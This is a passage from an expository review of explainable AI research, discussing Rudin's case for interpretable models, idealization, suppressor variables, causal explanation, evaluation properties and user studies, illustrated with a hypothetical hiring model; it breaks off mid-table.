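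Naveed and colleagues suspect that highlighted words tend to reflect statistical correlations the classifier has learned, which people do not regard as signs of a fake. If so, an explanation that cites missing personal detail describes how people judge reviews rather than how the classifier does. A reader who relied on it could not predict how the classifier would treat a fake review full of personal detail. Ratings would not expose this problem, because they measure how well people think they understand. The explanation might still help someone judge the review, but only as general advice about reviews.

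### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this kind of trade-off is unacceptable when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation simpler than the black box must misrepresent it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust the explanation or the model.

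Rudin adds that matching the model's outputs is not enough, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin objects that ProPublica's model couldn't show whether COMPAS depends on race, but does not claim to know what COMPAS computes. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

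Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of a photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, though one marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, give a similar example, a map that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult". The teeth may matter, but the map doesn't show whether the model responded to their whiteness or to the smile.

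Rudin's remedy is to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in the first place. DARPA assumed that this would reduce accuracy, but Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype one in a hundred of these, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain a mistake. In a project on New York's electricity grid, Rudin's team found that the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results helped far more, because it exposed errors in the data.

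The recommendation is convincing for a hiring model that uses years of experience and test results, but less so for one that analyzes cover letters or video interviews. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and argues only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into deep learning models.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to a surrogate that stands in for the whole model. The earlier counterfactual, that an ordinary gap would have brought the applicant's score to 47, is exactly true because it comes from running the model itself, yet it can't replace the model. The 90 per cent argument also holds only if nobody can spot the bad cases, but the company can run the surrogate and the model on the same applicant and see whether they agree. This check can't show whether they agree for the same reasons, so the COMPAS example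 is Rudin's better argument.

### Rationalization or idealization

Many critics call post hoc explanations rationalizations. Afroogh and colleagues mention people who choose a seat because of which hand they favour and then explain the choice by comfort or lighting. LIME might seem to do something similar for a neural network, since it fits a short linear formula that is nothing like the network's own computation and matches its outputs only imperfectly. Critics infer that the user gets a plausible story and little real understanding.

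The philosopher Fleisher (2022) answers this objection with an argument that Sullivan (2024) examines in *SIDEs*. Fleisher grants that LIME computes something different from the network and matches it imperfectly, but denies that this prevents understanding, because many good scientific models also differ from what they describe. For example, the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they never interact. They do interact, but a student who learns the law still understands something new about gases. Philosophers of science call such a deliberate distortion an *idealization*.

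Fleisher argues that idealizations have several benefits and that LIME shares them. One is simplicity, since a person could work through a LIME formula with pen and paper. Another is that they show which factors don't matter. Physicists set molecular interactions to zero to show that they can be ignored under ordinary conditions, and LIME similarly gives unimportant inputs a score of zero.

Idealizations can also isolate one causal pattern among many. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists model an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect evolution, but setting them aside makes it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run. LIME similarly ignores large changes to an input and focuses on small ones, which applicants are more likely to be able to make.

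This reply counters the claim that an unfaithful model can't produce understanding even in principle, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a particular LIME explanation does. Physicists have tested the gas law and know roughly where it stops working, whereas a hiring manager looking at a bar chart of attributions usually has no idea where the chart stops being reliable. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often contradict one another and that successful uses may currently be rare.

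### When a simplification misleads

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with an idealization that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The shortcut put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms and was later dropped. The gas law and the Dutch model both contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain why the Dutch model is worse.

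One difference between the gas law and the nitrogen model is whether the distortion changes the answer. Physicists can add molecular interactions back into the gas law as a series of extra terms, which hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. Adding the missing kilometres back into the nitrogen model, however, changes the answer about who is responsible for the pollution. Sullivan takes this standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the thing being explained.

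The same test works for the rejected applicant. Suppose the company mentions the career gap and leaves out the degree. The omission does no harm if the applicant wants to know what would have got them shortlisted, since an ordinary gap would have been enough and a typical degree would not. If the cut-off had been 48 instead of 45, the same explanation of the same model would have been misleading, because neither change would have been enough by itself, though both together would have brought the score to 50.

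So nobody can judge a simplification without knowing its purpose. Under Sullivan's framework, designers should state the purpose of an explanation, the kind of idealization it uses, the values behind that choice, the rules for measuring success, and how users will see the result. Strevens's rule is only one option, and it is strict. The bat model breaks it because population size does affect evolution. LIME also breaks it whenever it gives a score of zero to an input that would matter if it changed a lot.

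Sullivan concludes that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail as idealizations. In one set of tests that Sullivan cites, the best attribution method approached only 85 per cent agreement with the black box. How much this matters depends on where the disagreements fall, and there is some reason for pessimism because, as Afroogh and colleagues point out, explanation models tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary. An applicant who misses a shortlist by one point is in that region, and probably has more use for an explanation than someone who misses it by thirty.

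Páez concludes from cases like these that the subway map must still show the right stations, lines and intersections, and that its users have to know they can't use it to estimate walking distances. Similarly, the user of a surrogate needs to know where it is and isn't reliable. An explanation without this information is hard to defend as an idealization, even if it happens to be accurate.

### Two arguments that XAI defeats itself

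Afroogh and colleagues do not think compromises like these can fix post hoc explanation, because of what they call a deep-superficial paradox. Deep explanations capture how a complex model works but are too complicated for most users. Superficial ones, such as a bar chart of important features, are easy to follow but incomplete or untrue. In their view, XAI therefore can't produce explanations that are both truthful and useful.

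The premise about deep explanations is reasonable for a large network and a user without training. The premise about simple ones is much weaker, because it treats omission as inaccuracy. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish the two in their own glossary, where completeness is how much detail an explanation gives about the model and faithfulness is whether that detail is accurate. The counterfactual about the career gap is true and easy to follow, though it omits nearly everything about the model. There is a real trade-off here, but not a paradox. The trade-off is severe for a question like "How does this network rank people?", to which any short answer will be rough, but many questions are narrower.

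Their other argument concerns a black box, *M*₁, and the surrogate that explains it, *M*₂. Either *M*₂ matches *M*₁ completely and faithfully or it does not.

- If it does, both models are interpretable and the surrogate is superfluous.
- If it does not, the relationship between the two models is opaque, and explaining it takes a third model, *M*₃. If *M*₃ is complete, it makes the whole arrangement unnecessary. If it is incomplete, it requires an *M*₄, and so on without end.

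Afroogh and colleagues conclude that a surrogate either eliminates itself or leads to an infinite regress, and compare this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an incomplete explanation needs another model to explain it. The short decision tree in the earlier example matched nine out of ten of the ranking model's shortlisting decisions. The developer can find out how the two relate without a third model, by running both on several thousand applications, counting the disagreements and looking at which applicants they involve. This may leave the developer with further questions, but so does every explanation. The gas law leaves out molecular interactions, and a student can still learn from it without first having a theory of how it relates to a complete account of the gas. If incompleteness always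 called for another explanation, no explanation in science would be adequate.

The other half of the argument is better because it is essentially Rudin's point that if a simple surrogate really did everything the black box does, the company should use the surrogate. The company would then have used an opaque model to find an interpretable one, which is a good result and involves no contradiction. Nor does Afroogh and colleagues' definition imply that a complete surrogate could replace the original, since it requires only that the surrogate represent the original's mechanisms "in sufficient detail". Detail that is sufficient for an applicant who wants to know about career gaps is not sufficient to replace the model. A surrogate that is openly only partly accurate doesn't create a paradox like that of Russell's set, which leads to a contradiction whether or not it contains itself.

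When an explanation looks wrong, it can still be hard to tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of a language model that assigned scanning protocols in neuroradiology. Removing the words that an attribution method highlighted made the model much less accurate, which suggested that the highlighting was faithful, but expert reviewers found that it often missed the clinically decisive concepts. The model might have been relying on the wrong words, the highlighting might have missed part of what the model relied on, or the removal test might have been too crude to tell. Rudin also complains that anyone who adds an explanation model to a black box has to troubleshoot both.

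### Faithful to the model, uninformative about the world

The highlighted input can also look irrelevant when neither the model nor the explanation is wrong. Suppose a company gives applicants a skills test that comes in several versions, some easier than others, and assigns the versions at random. Let *z* be an applicant's skill and *d* the number of points the test version adds for being easy, both measured from the average. The test score is then *x*₁ = *z* + *d*. The company also records how easy each version was, so *x*₂ = *d*. The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers everyone's skill perfectly.

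An applicant with a skill of 3 who takes a version worth 2 extra points has *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 2, and the model outputs 3. Measured from a baseline of zero, the attributions are +5 for the test score and −2 for the version. These attributions describe the calculation exactly, but *x*₂ carries no information about *z*, because the versions were random. A manager would be wrong to conclude from the −2 that people who take easy versions are less skilled. An applicant would also be wrong to complain that the version had counted against them, since the model subtracts only the points that the easy version added.

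An input like *x*₂, which is useful only in combination with another input, is called a suppressor variable. Among applicants who scored 5, those whose version was worth 2 points have a skill of 3, and those whose version was worth 4 have a skill of 1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses an example that is the same apart from a sign. It also analyses a case in which the second input only correlates with the noise in the first. For every unit of weight on the first input, the best linear model then puts a weight of −*c*·*s*₁/*s*₂ on the second, where *c* is the correlation and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs. If *c* is 0.8 and *s*₁ is twice *s*₂, the second input carries no information about the outcome but gets 1.6 times the weight of the informative first input, in the opposite direction.

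Haufe and colleagues propose a test for attribution methods, the *statistical association property*, which requires a method to give an input a non-zero score only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome. LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and at least some versions of Shapley values fail this test. The common check of removing an input and seeing whether performance drops also fails. Without *x*₂, the model in the example would output 5 instead of 3, so the check would count *x*₂ as important.

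Choosing an interpretable model does not help either, because people can misread even a model as simple as *x*₁ − *x*₂. Rudin says explicitly that "explanation" in this debate means how a model works, not how the world works, so this is no objection to Rudin's argument. But it limits what Rudin's remedy can achieve for anyone who wants to learn about the world from the model.

Confusing the two could have serious consequences in hiring. Suppose the skills test underrates women by two points, and the model uses sex as an input to correct for this. An attribution method will show that sex affects the ranking, and a regulator might take this as proof of discrimination, although the model is removing a bias in the test. Haufe and colleagues make the general point that a weight on a protected characteristic can mean either that the model exploits the characteristic or that it cancels the characteristic's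 influence on something else, and that attributions don't show which.

They trace the problem to how researchers develop explanation methods. Someone invents an algorithm and shows that its results look sensible on a few datasets, but never defines what a correct result would be. With LIME, they argue, the algorithm serves as the definition of importance, so it can't be wrong. They want researchers to start from what a particular person needs to know, turn that into a formal problem with a criterion of correctness, and only then design a method. Developers could test the method on artificial data built so that the right answer is known in advance. An existing method called Pattern passes in this example. It scores each input by how it varies with the model's output, and since *x*₂ is unrelated to *z*, its score is zero.

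A score of zero would be the wrong answer for a developer who wanted to know which inputs are safe to delete, because the model fails without *x*₂. Haufe and colleagues accept that different questions need different criteria, which seems to be the main lesson of the example. The −2 is correct about the calculation, and the zero is correct about what the input reveals about skill. If an attribution is presented without its question, people may read it as the answer to whichever question they had in mind.

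It is unclear how often suppressors cause trouble in real applications. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested various methods on artificial data and found that they could not rule suppressors out. The paper describes the practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

### Explanation as a causal problem

Haufe and colleagues expect many notions of correctness, one for each kind of question. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise", looks for a single foundation beneath them. Many researchers blame the field's disagreements on the lack of a ground truth for explanations. Karimi replies that there is a ground truth, namely the causal model of whatever system the question is about, and that researchers have mostly neglected to look for it. (Haufe and Karimi both also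 signed Afroogh and colleagues' paper, which proposes to replace XAI, although their own papers try to repair it.)

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, an equation that gives each variable's value from its causes, and a probability distribution over outside influences. In the skills test, the outside influences are *z* and *d*, and the equations are *x*₁ = *z* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d* and output = *x*₁ − *x*₂. With such a model, we can calculate how changing one variable would affect the others.

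This helps clarify what the model would have output if *x*₂ had been 4 instead of 2, which attributions leave ambiguous. If the applicant had taken an easier version, *d* would have been 4, the test score would have risen to 7, and the output would still have been 3. If a clerk had changed only the record of the version, the test score would have stayed at 5 and the output would have fallen to 1. The attribution of −2 reflects the second kind of change, but an applicant who wonders whether the version mattered is asking about the first. Karimi similarly distinguishes the causal model of the world, used to answer questions about the data, from the causal model of the AI system, used to answer questions about its mechanisms.

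Karimi sorts the field's questions into six types, from "What underlying factors generate the data?" to "Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?", and offers two theorems about them. The first is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six accurately and completely, given standard assumptions such as no unmeasured common causes. The second is that the true model is also necessary, because any other model will get at least one question wrong.

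The necessity theorem is less powerful than it sounds, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its premises. Karimi defines an accurate answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi anticipates the objection that this is a tautology and replies that the theorems define an ideal, as statisticians define the best possible classifier even though they can rarely build it. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not show that anyone needs the whole causal model. The applicant asking about the test version needs three equations, and would be no worse off if the company's causal model were wrong about something else. Karimi concedes that correlational explanations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge a person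 needs depends on what they want to do.

Finding the causal model is also a problem. Even with unlimited observational data, several causal structures often fit equally well, so researchers would need experiments or prior knowledge to choose between them. Karimi thinks it is better to work on this problem openly than to keep producing methods that nobody can check.

The developer of a neural network already has its exact causal model, in the form of every parameter and connection, but can't understand it. Karimi proposes causal abstraction, which groups many small mechanisms into a few variables that people can reason about. This again raises the question of which details can safely be left out. Karimi accepts that there is no single correct way to divide a system into variables and that the right level of detail depends on the audience. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that there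 is one ground truth to find. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) classes that idea as a realist assumption, because it supposes that explanations exist independently of the people who look for them. The conflict doesn't arise in a more modest version of the idea, in which someone first chooses the question and the variables, and whether an answer is right then depends on the system. People can test the answer by changing the inputs and seeing what happens.

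## Plausibility, stability and other measured properties

A full list of a network's parameters would be a faithful explanation but useless to most people, so researchers also score explanations on many other properties. At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues ran in 2025, Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications, which together proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI systems. Many of these are different names for the same idea. "Stability", "robustness" and "continuity", for example, can all mean that similar inputs receive similar explanations.

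*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reduces the properties found in the literature to twelve. The first six in the table concern an explanation's content, the next three its presentation and the last three its user.

| Property | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Reflects what the model computes (faithfulness) |
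| Completeness | Covers enough of the model's behaviour |
| Consistency | Stays the same for identical inputs |
| Continuity | Stays similar for similar inputs (stability) |
| Contrastivity | Shows why this output occurred instead of another |
| Covariate complexity | Uses concepts that people understand |
| Compactness | Is short (simplicity) |
| Composition | Has a clear format and structure |
| Confidence | Includes how certain the model or the explanation is |
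| Context | Suits the user's needs and expertise |
| Coherence | Fits what people already know (plausibility) |
| Controllability | Lets the user interact with it |

A computer can score several of these properties without human participants. This helps developers because small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far too many to test on people. The scores are *proxy measures*, which are easy to compute and stand in for something harder to find out, such as whether anyone understands the model better. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, whose 2017 framework for evaluating explanations is widely used, thought proxies worked best for types of model that user studies had already shown people could interpret.

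### Simplicity, completeness and actionability

The usual measure of simplicity for a feature attribution is the number of inputs with a non-zero score. An explanation that mentions only the applicant's career gap and degree scores 2, and one that lists forty features scores 40. People can only keep a few things in mind, so shorter explanations are often easier to use. But *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) points out that an explanation that gives every input a zero gets the best possible score, even though it contains no information.

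This is the simplest case of a measured property replacing the aim it stood for. A researcher wants managers to understand the ranking and expects shorter explanations to help, so they measure length and tune the method to reduce it. Only the last step is unreasonable, because it rewards deleting information whether or not the managers need it. Nofshin and colleagues avoid this by making each explanation as faithful as possible within its length limit.

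A common test of completeness is whether the attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average one. The rejected applicant's Shapley values pass this test, but they do not show how the score would change if one input changed. Seeing −7.5 for the career gap, the applicant might infer that a gap of ordinary length would have raised their score from 38 to 45.5, still below the cut-off of 46, and conclude that the gap alone had not kept them off the list. They would be wrong, because the model would have given them 47.

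Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, use "completeness" for whether an explanation covers enough for its intended use. In their example, a heat map correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram, but it does not help with the diagnosis if the radiologist had already found the lesion. Completeness in this sense helps understanding, but scoring it requires knowing what the radiologist needs. Adding detail also makes an explanation longer, and beyond some point this makes it harder to understand.

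Actionability is whether an explanation helps someone decide what to do. A counterfactual such as "be ten years younger" can be entirely faithful and still useless to an applicant. Developers often restrict counterfactuals to inputs that people can change, which a program can check. A better measure is whether people who receive the explanation reach their goal.

Actionability is only loosely connected to understanding. An applicant who learns that adding "project management" to their CV would get them shortlisted may have no idea why it works. Actionable explanations can also hide information that other people need. A tool that leaves out everything applicants can't change will omit sex and past parental leave, which someone checking for discrimination is looking for.

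### Stability

Researchers measure stability by comparing an input's explanation with those of nearby inputs. In the version Nofshin and colleagues use, *x* is an input, *w* is its list of attributions, and *x*′ is any other input within a distance *r* of *x*, with attributions *w*′. The score is the largest value of ‖*w* − *w*′‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖, that is, the biggest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. Lower scores are better.

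Suppose that, for applicants with an unrelated degree, the hiring model deducts three points when a career gap reaches four months, and another three at seven, ten, thirteen and sixteen months. The deduction averages about one point a month. One explanation method measures the average effect of changing the gap by a month in either direction. For an applicant with a fourteen-month gap, it reports that gap length makes no difference. For an applicant with a fifteen-month gap, it reports an average deduction of 1.5 points a month, because the model would deduct three points at sixteen months. The explanations differ by 1.5 for inputs one month apart, so the method's stability score is 1.5. Another method reports the long-run trend of one point a month for both applicants, so it gets a perfect score of zero.

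The stable explanation is easier to remember and to apply to other people. But it hides the fact that the model's output changes in steps, which someone just past a step would probably want to know. A method that gave every applicant the same explanation regardless of their CV would also score zero. So stability can help people grasp a general pattern, but it conflicts with faithfulness where the model's output changes abruptly.

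### Plausibility

Researchers measure plausibility by asking people how reasonable an explanation seems or, more cheaply, by comparing it with one supplied by a person. Suppose a recruiter marks four lines of a CV as important, and an attribution method highlights five, including three of the recruiter's four. The two selections cover six different lines and share three, so the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

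Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, argue against optimizing explanations for plausibility. If developers do not also check faithfulness, an explanation method can learn to imitate human reasons regardless of what the model is doing. If they do require faithfulness, the model itself has to reason as people do, even where another way of reasoning works better.

Their strongest argument is that a method tuned for plausibility gives sensible reasons for wrong decisions as well as right ones. People normally take a sensible reason as a sign of a sensible decision, so users who do not notice the problem will trust the model too much, while those who do may stop trusting it even when it is right. Neither group can use the explanations to tell good decisions from bad ones.

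Suppose the hiring model is right nine times out of ten. Tool A's explanations have an overlap of 0.8 with the recruiter's, whether the model is right or wrong. Tool B's have an overlap of 0.7 when the model is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, which averages 0.66. A benchmark based on average plausibility would rank tool A first, but only tool B helps the manager spot the wrong decisions.

The best reply is that people can't do much with an explanation unless they can connect it to something they know. Jin and colleagues' own earlier study with neurosurgeons supports this. The doctors preferred explanations that missed some important parts of a brain scan to ones that highlighted irrelevant parts, which they found confusing. Jin and colleagues respond that the form of the explanation is at fault, since a heat map shows which areas the model relied on but not what it detected in them. They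 want explanations to use human "language" but not necessarily the "words" a human would have chosen. This answers part of the objection, but people also notice that something is wrong by comparing an explanation with what they already know, so evaluators still have a reason to measure plausibility.

Jin and colleagues accept this. They suggest using overlap as an easy substitute for a person's reaction, then scoring each tool by how closely plausibility tracks whether the decision was correct. Tool B would score higher. Their argument is therefore against maximizing plausibility, not against measuring it. Their claim that optimizing it is "always ineffective" for understanding goes too far, because if two explanations are equally faithful and one refers to "time between jobs" while the other refers to "feature 117", developers should choose the familiar one.

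Plausibility is also only as good a warning sign as the knowledge of the person judging it. A ranking that penalises career gaps will seem plausible to a manager who believes that people with such gaps are unreliable.

Nauta and colleagues think the most promising direction for XAI is to build measures of explanation quality into model training. A bad measure would then do more harm, because the model itself would adapt to it.

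### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Faithfulness looks like a safer target, since it concerns the model and not people's reactions. But researchers test it in several ways, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that the same method can pass some tests and fail others. Three common kinds for attributions are:

- *Randomization tests* replace the model's learned parameters with random numbers. The explanation should change, because the model has changed.
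- *Perturbation tests* alter or remove the inputs with the highest scores and record how much the output moves.
- *Retraining tests* remove those inputs from the data, train a new model and record how much accuracy falls.

The randomization test exists because some heat maps for image classifiers look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. To a person, the outline of a dog looks like a good reason for the label "dog". Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that turned the classifier's parameters into meaningless scores would pass, because new parameters would produce new scores.

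A correct explanation can pass a perturbation test and fail a retraining test. Suppose the hiring model relies on years of experience and ignores age, although the two are nearly interchangeable in the company's data. An explanation that attributes the score entirely to experience passes the perturbation test, because changing experience changes the score. It fails the retraining test, because a model retrained without experience can use age instead and lose almost no accuracy. The retraining test shows whether a model could do without a feature, but an applicant who wants to know why they were rejected needs the perturbation test, which shows what this model uses.

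Even a single test can favor a different explanation when its settings change. One standard measure uses the explanation to predict the model's output for inputs near the original and averages the squared errors. The result depends on what counts as near. For the applicant with the fourteen-month gap, the first method's explanation was that gap length makes no difference. If the test varies the gap by one month, this explanation is exactly right and the long-run trend is off by one point. If the test shortens the gap to five months, the trend correctly predicts a gain of nine points and the first explanation is off by nine.

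The other properties have the same problem. Nofshin and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 100 mathematical formulations of explanation properties, including more than 20 for robustness. A developer who chooses among them after seeing the results can make most methods look good.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

User studies could show which of these measures matter, but they are rare. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading computer science conferences. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing.

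Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They date the papers to 2023–2024, although their detailed results also cover ICLR 2025. Of these papers, 77 per cent proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what they were trying to achieve. Some 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 per cent claimed to have run a user study.

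The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20 fixed yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, without judging the quality of the work. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, or 88 per cent. With so small a check, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent, and there was only about one check per question. The figure for new methods is so high that some misreadings would hardly matter, but the 11 per cent for user studies could be quite wrong. The same procedure gave about 19 per cent for explainability papers at a computer vision conference and 20 per cent at a language processing one.

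*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), found 18,254 papers and preprints on XAI from the past decade but could confirm that only 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent, had tested explanations on people. This is best read as a lower bound. They searched titles and abstracts for a word like "human" or "user" closely followed by one like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and read only the 253 papers that matched. "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. The 18,254 can also include papers that merely apply an existing method to, say, medical data.

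Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search missed nine studies out of ten, the share would still be only 7 per cent. For papers at the main AI conferences, a better estimate is between one in ten and one in five, which is still low for a field that aims to make systems understandable to people. The quality of the studies is also a problem. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many measured little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable.

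### Which properties people want for which use

Even without experiments, researchers can ask people which properties they need. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 XAI experts and 32 people with investing experience to rate twelve properties from 1 to 5 for several uses of an AI system. Each expert considered one of five applications, including hiring, and the investors considered an investment tool. The table gives combined averages for three of the uses.

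| Property | Supporting a decision | Learning about a subject | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Stability | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 4.04 | 4.28 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Plausibility | 3.43 | 3.36 | 3.27 |

The importance of completeness varies most between uses. Someone making a single decision needs to understand only the part of the model that affects it, while an auditor needs to understand the rest too and will accept a more difficult explanation to do so. Stability matters most to people who want to learn a pattern they can reuse. Plausibility ranked low for every use, even though many benchmarks reward it.

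Participants also gave high ratings to two properties that few methods provide: communicating the model's uncertainty (4.20 across all uses) and disclosing the explanation's own limits (4.27). A hiring manager would presumably want to know that the model has seen very few applicants with long gaps, but reporting this would not improve a tool's score on any measure of simplicity or stability.

These ratings are opinions from 67 people about imagined situations. Liao and colleagues warn that the ratings may not match how people behave, and someone who rates plausibility low on a questionnaire may still be misled by a plausible explanation. The ratings are more useful as a source of predictions to test.

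### Treating a property as a hypothesis

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose to do this testing systematically, which they call *task-grounded objective evaluation*. Researchers would name a task and the people who perform it, predict that a property such as stability or simplicity improves their performance, and test the prediction with real participants rather than assume the property is good in general. If the prediction holds, developers can use the automated score for that task as a cheaper complement to studies with people, though not as a full replacement. Otherwise, they should drop the score for that task.

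Nofshin and colleagues had already tried something close to this. They constructed attributions with chosen combinations of simplicity and stability, each as faithful as those constraints allowed, and gave them to simulated users. Each simulated user was a decision tree only two levels deep, because they assumed people can't learn more complicated rules in one session. They used the simulations to predict which properties would help with three tasks, and then ran a study with real people.

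As predicted, faithfulness mattered for detecting whether the model had used a forbidden input and for predicting its output, stability mattered for answering what-if questions, and the value of simplicity depended on how much mental effort users could spend. However, Nofshin and colleagues chose artificial models in which the properties were known to conflict, and recommended test questions that were most likely to reveal a difference. Their results show that different tasks can require different properties, but not how large the effect would be in an ordinary hiring system.

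Stability in hiring would suit such a test. Stumpf and colleagues' report includes it among its criteria for judging whether a hiring system is fair, because an attribution describes only one candidate and nobody can generalise from it if similar candidates receive very different explanations. To test this, an experimenter could show one group of participants the stable explanation of the stepped model, in which each month of gap deducts one point, and show a second group the explanation based on single-month changes. Both groups would then answer questions about what the model would do.

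One question might be whether the applicant with the fourteen-month gap would have made the shortlist with a five-month gap. The group with the stable explanation should do better, because that explanation gives the correct score of 47, while the other suggests that the score would have stayed at 38.

Another question might concern an applicant who is two points short of the cut-off and has a recorded gap of sixteen months, one more than the true figure. Correcting the record would add three points and put the applicant on the shortlist. Someone who relied on the stable explanation would expect only one extra point and might not complain. The explanation based on single months should do better here because it shows that small changes matter a lot at this point. Its estimate of 1.5 points a month is still too low, but it is closer.

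If the results came out this way, the company could use the stability score to choose explanations for applicants who want a general idea of how gaps affect their chances, but it should not do so for people checking their records for errors. A single rating of the tool as "stable" would hide this difference.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) suggests an order for such tests. It arranges aims and properties in a graph of dependencies. In the graph, accountability relies on faithfulness and robustness, for instance, so researchers would check those two first if accountability failed. This is a sensible way to organize the work, but the links come from the literature and the authors' judgement. The links are therefore hypotheses too, and the hiring example suggests that some of them hold only for particular tasks.

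Researchers would also have to repeat the tests, because an experiment can link a score to human performance only for the explanations its participants saw. Once developers optimize the score, they may produce explanations unlike any that were tested, such as one that is identical for every applicant and therefore perfectly stable.

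## Experiments on explanations, understanding and reliance

Some experiments test whether an explanation helps people predict a system's outputs or spot its faults. Many more test only whether people who see explanations make better decisions. Experiments that measure both in the same people are the most informative, because they can show whether someone who understands a system better also uses it better.

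### Understanding a model without using it better

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The first experiment divided 1,250 online workers into five groups. One group had no model, and the other four saw a model's price for each apartment. The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and the screen either showed or hid its weights. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded prices for typical apartments, so these four groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

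People who saw the weights of the two-input model were much better than the others at predicting its output, and by that measure they understood it best. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them, since it was more accurate on average than they were.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels.

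The later experiments suggest that visible weights drew people's attention away from the apartment itself, so they knew how the model worked but did not notice the case where that knowledge mattered. In one experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, a line of text told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. A hiring manager could similarly know a scorecard by heart and still overlook an applicant for whom it works poorly.

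Showing people a model doesn't always enable them to predict its output, either. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people types of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and asked them to work out the output or how it would differ if an input changed slightly. The more arithmetic steps a model required, the less accurate people were.

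### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

Suppose the hiring system recommends whether to interview each of 100 applicants and is right about 80 of them. The manager can accept a recommendation or reject it and decide alone. When deciding alone, the manager is right 60 per cent of the time and sometimes reaches the same answer as the system. The company then adds explanations, which make the manager more willing to accept both right and wrong recommendations.

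| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
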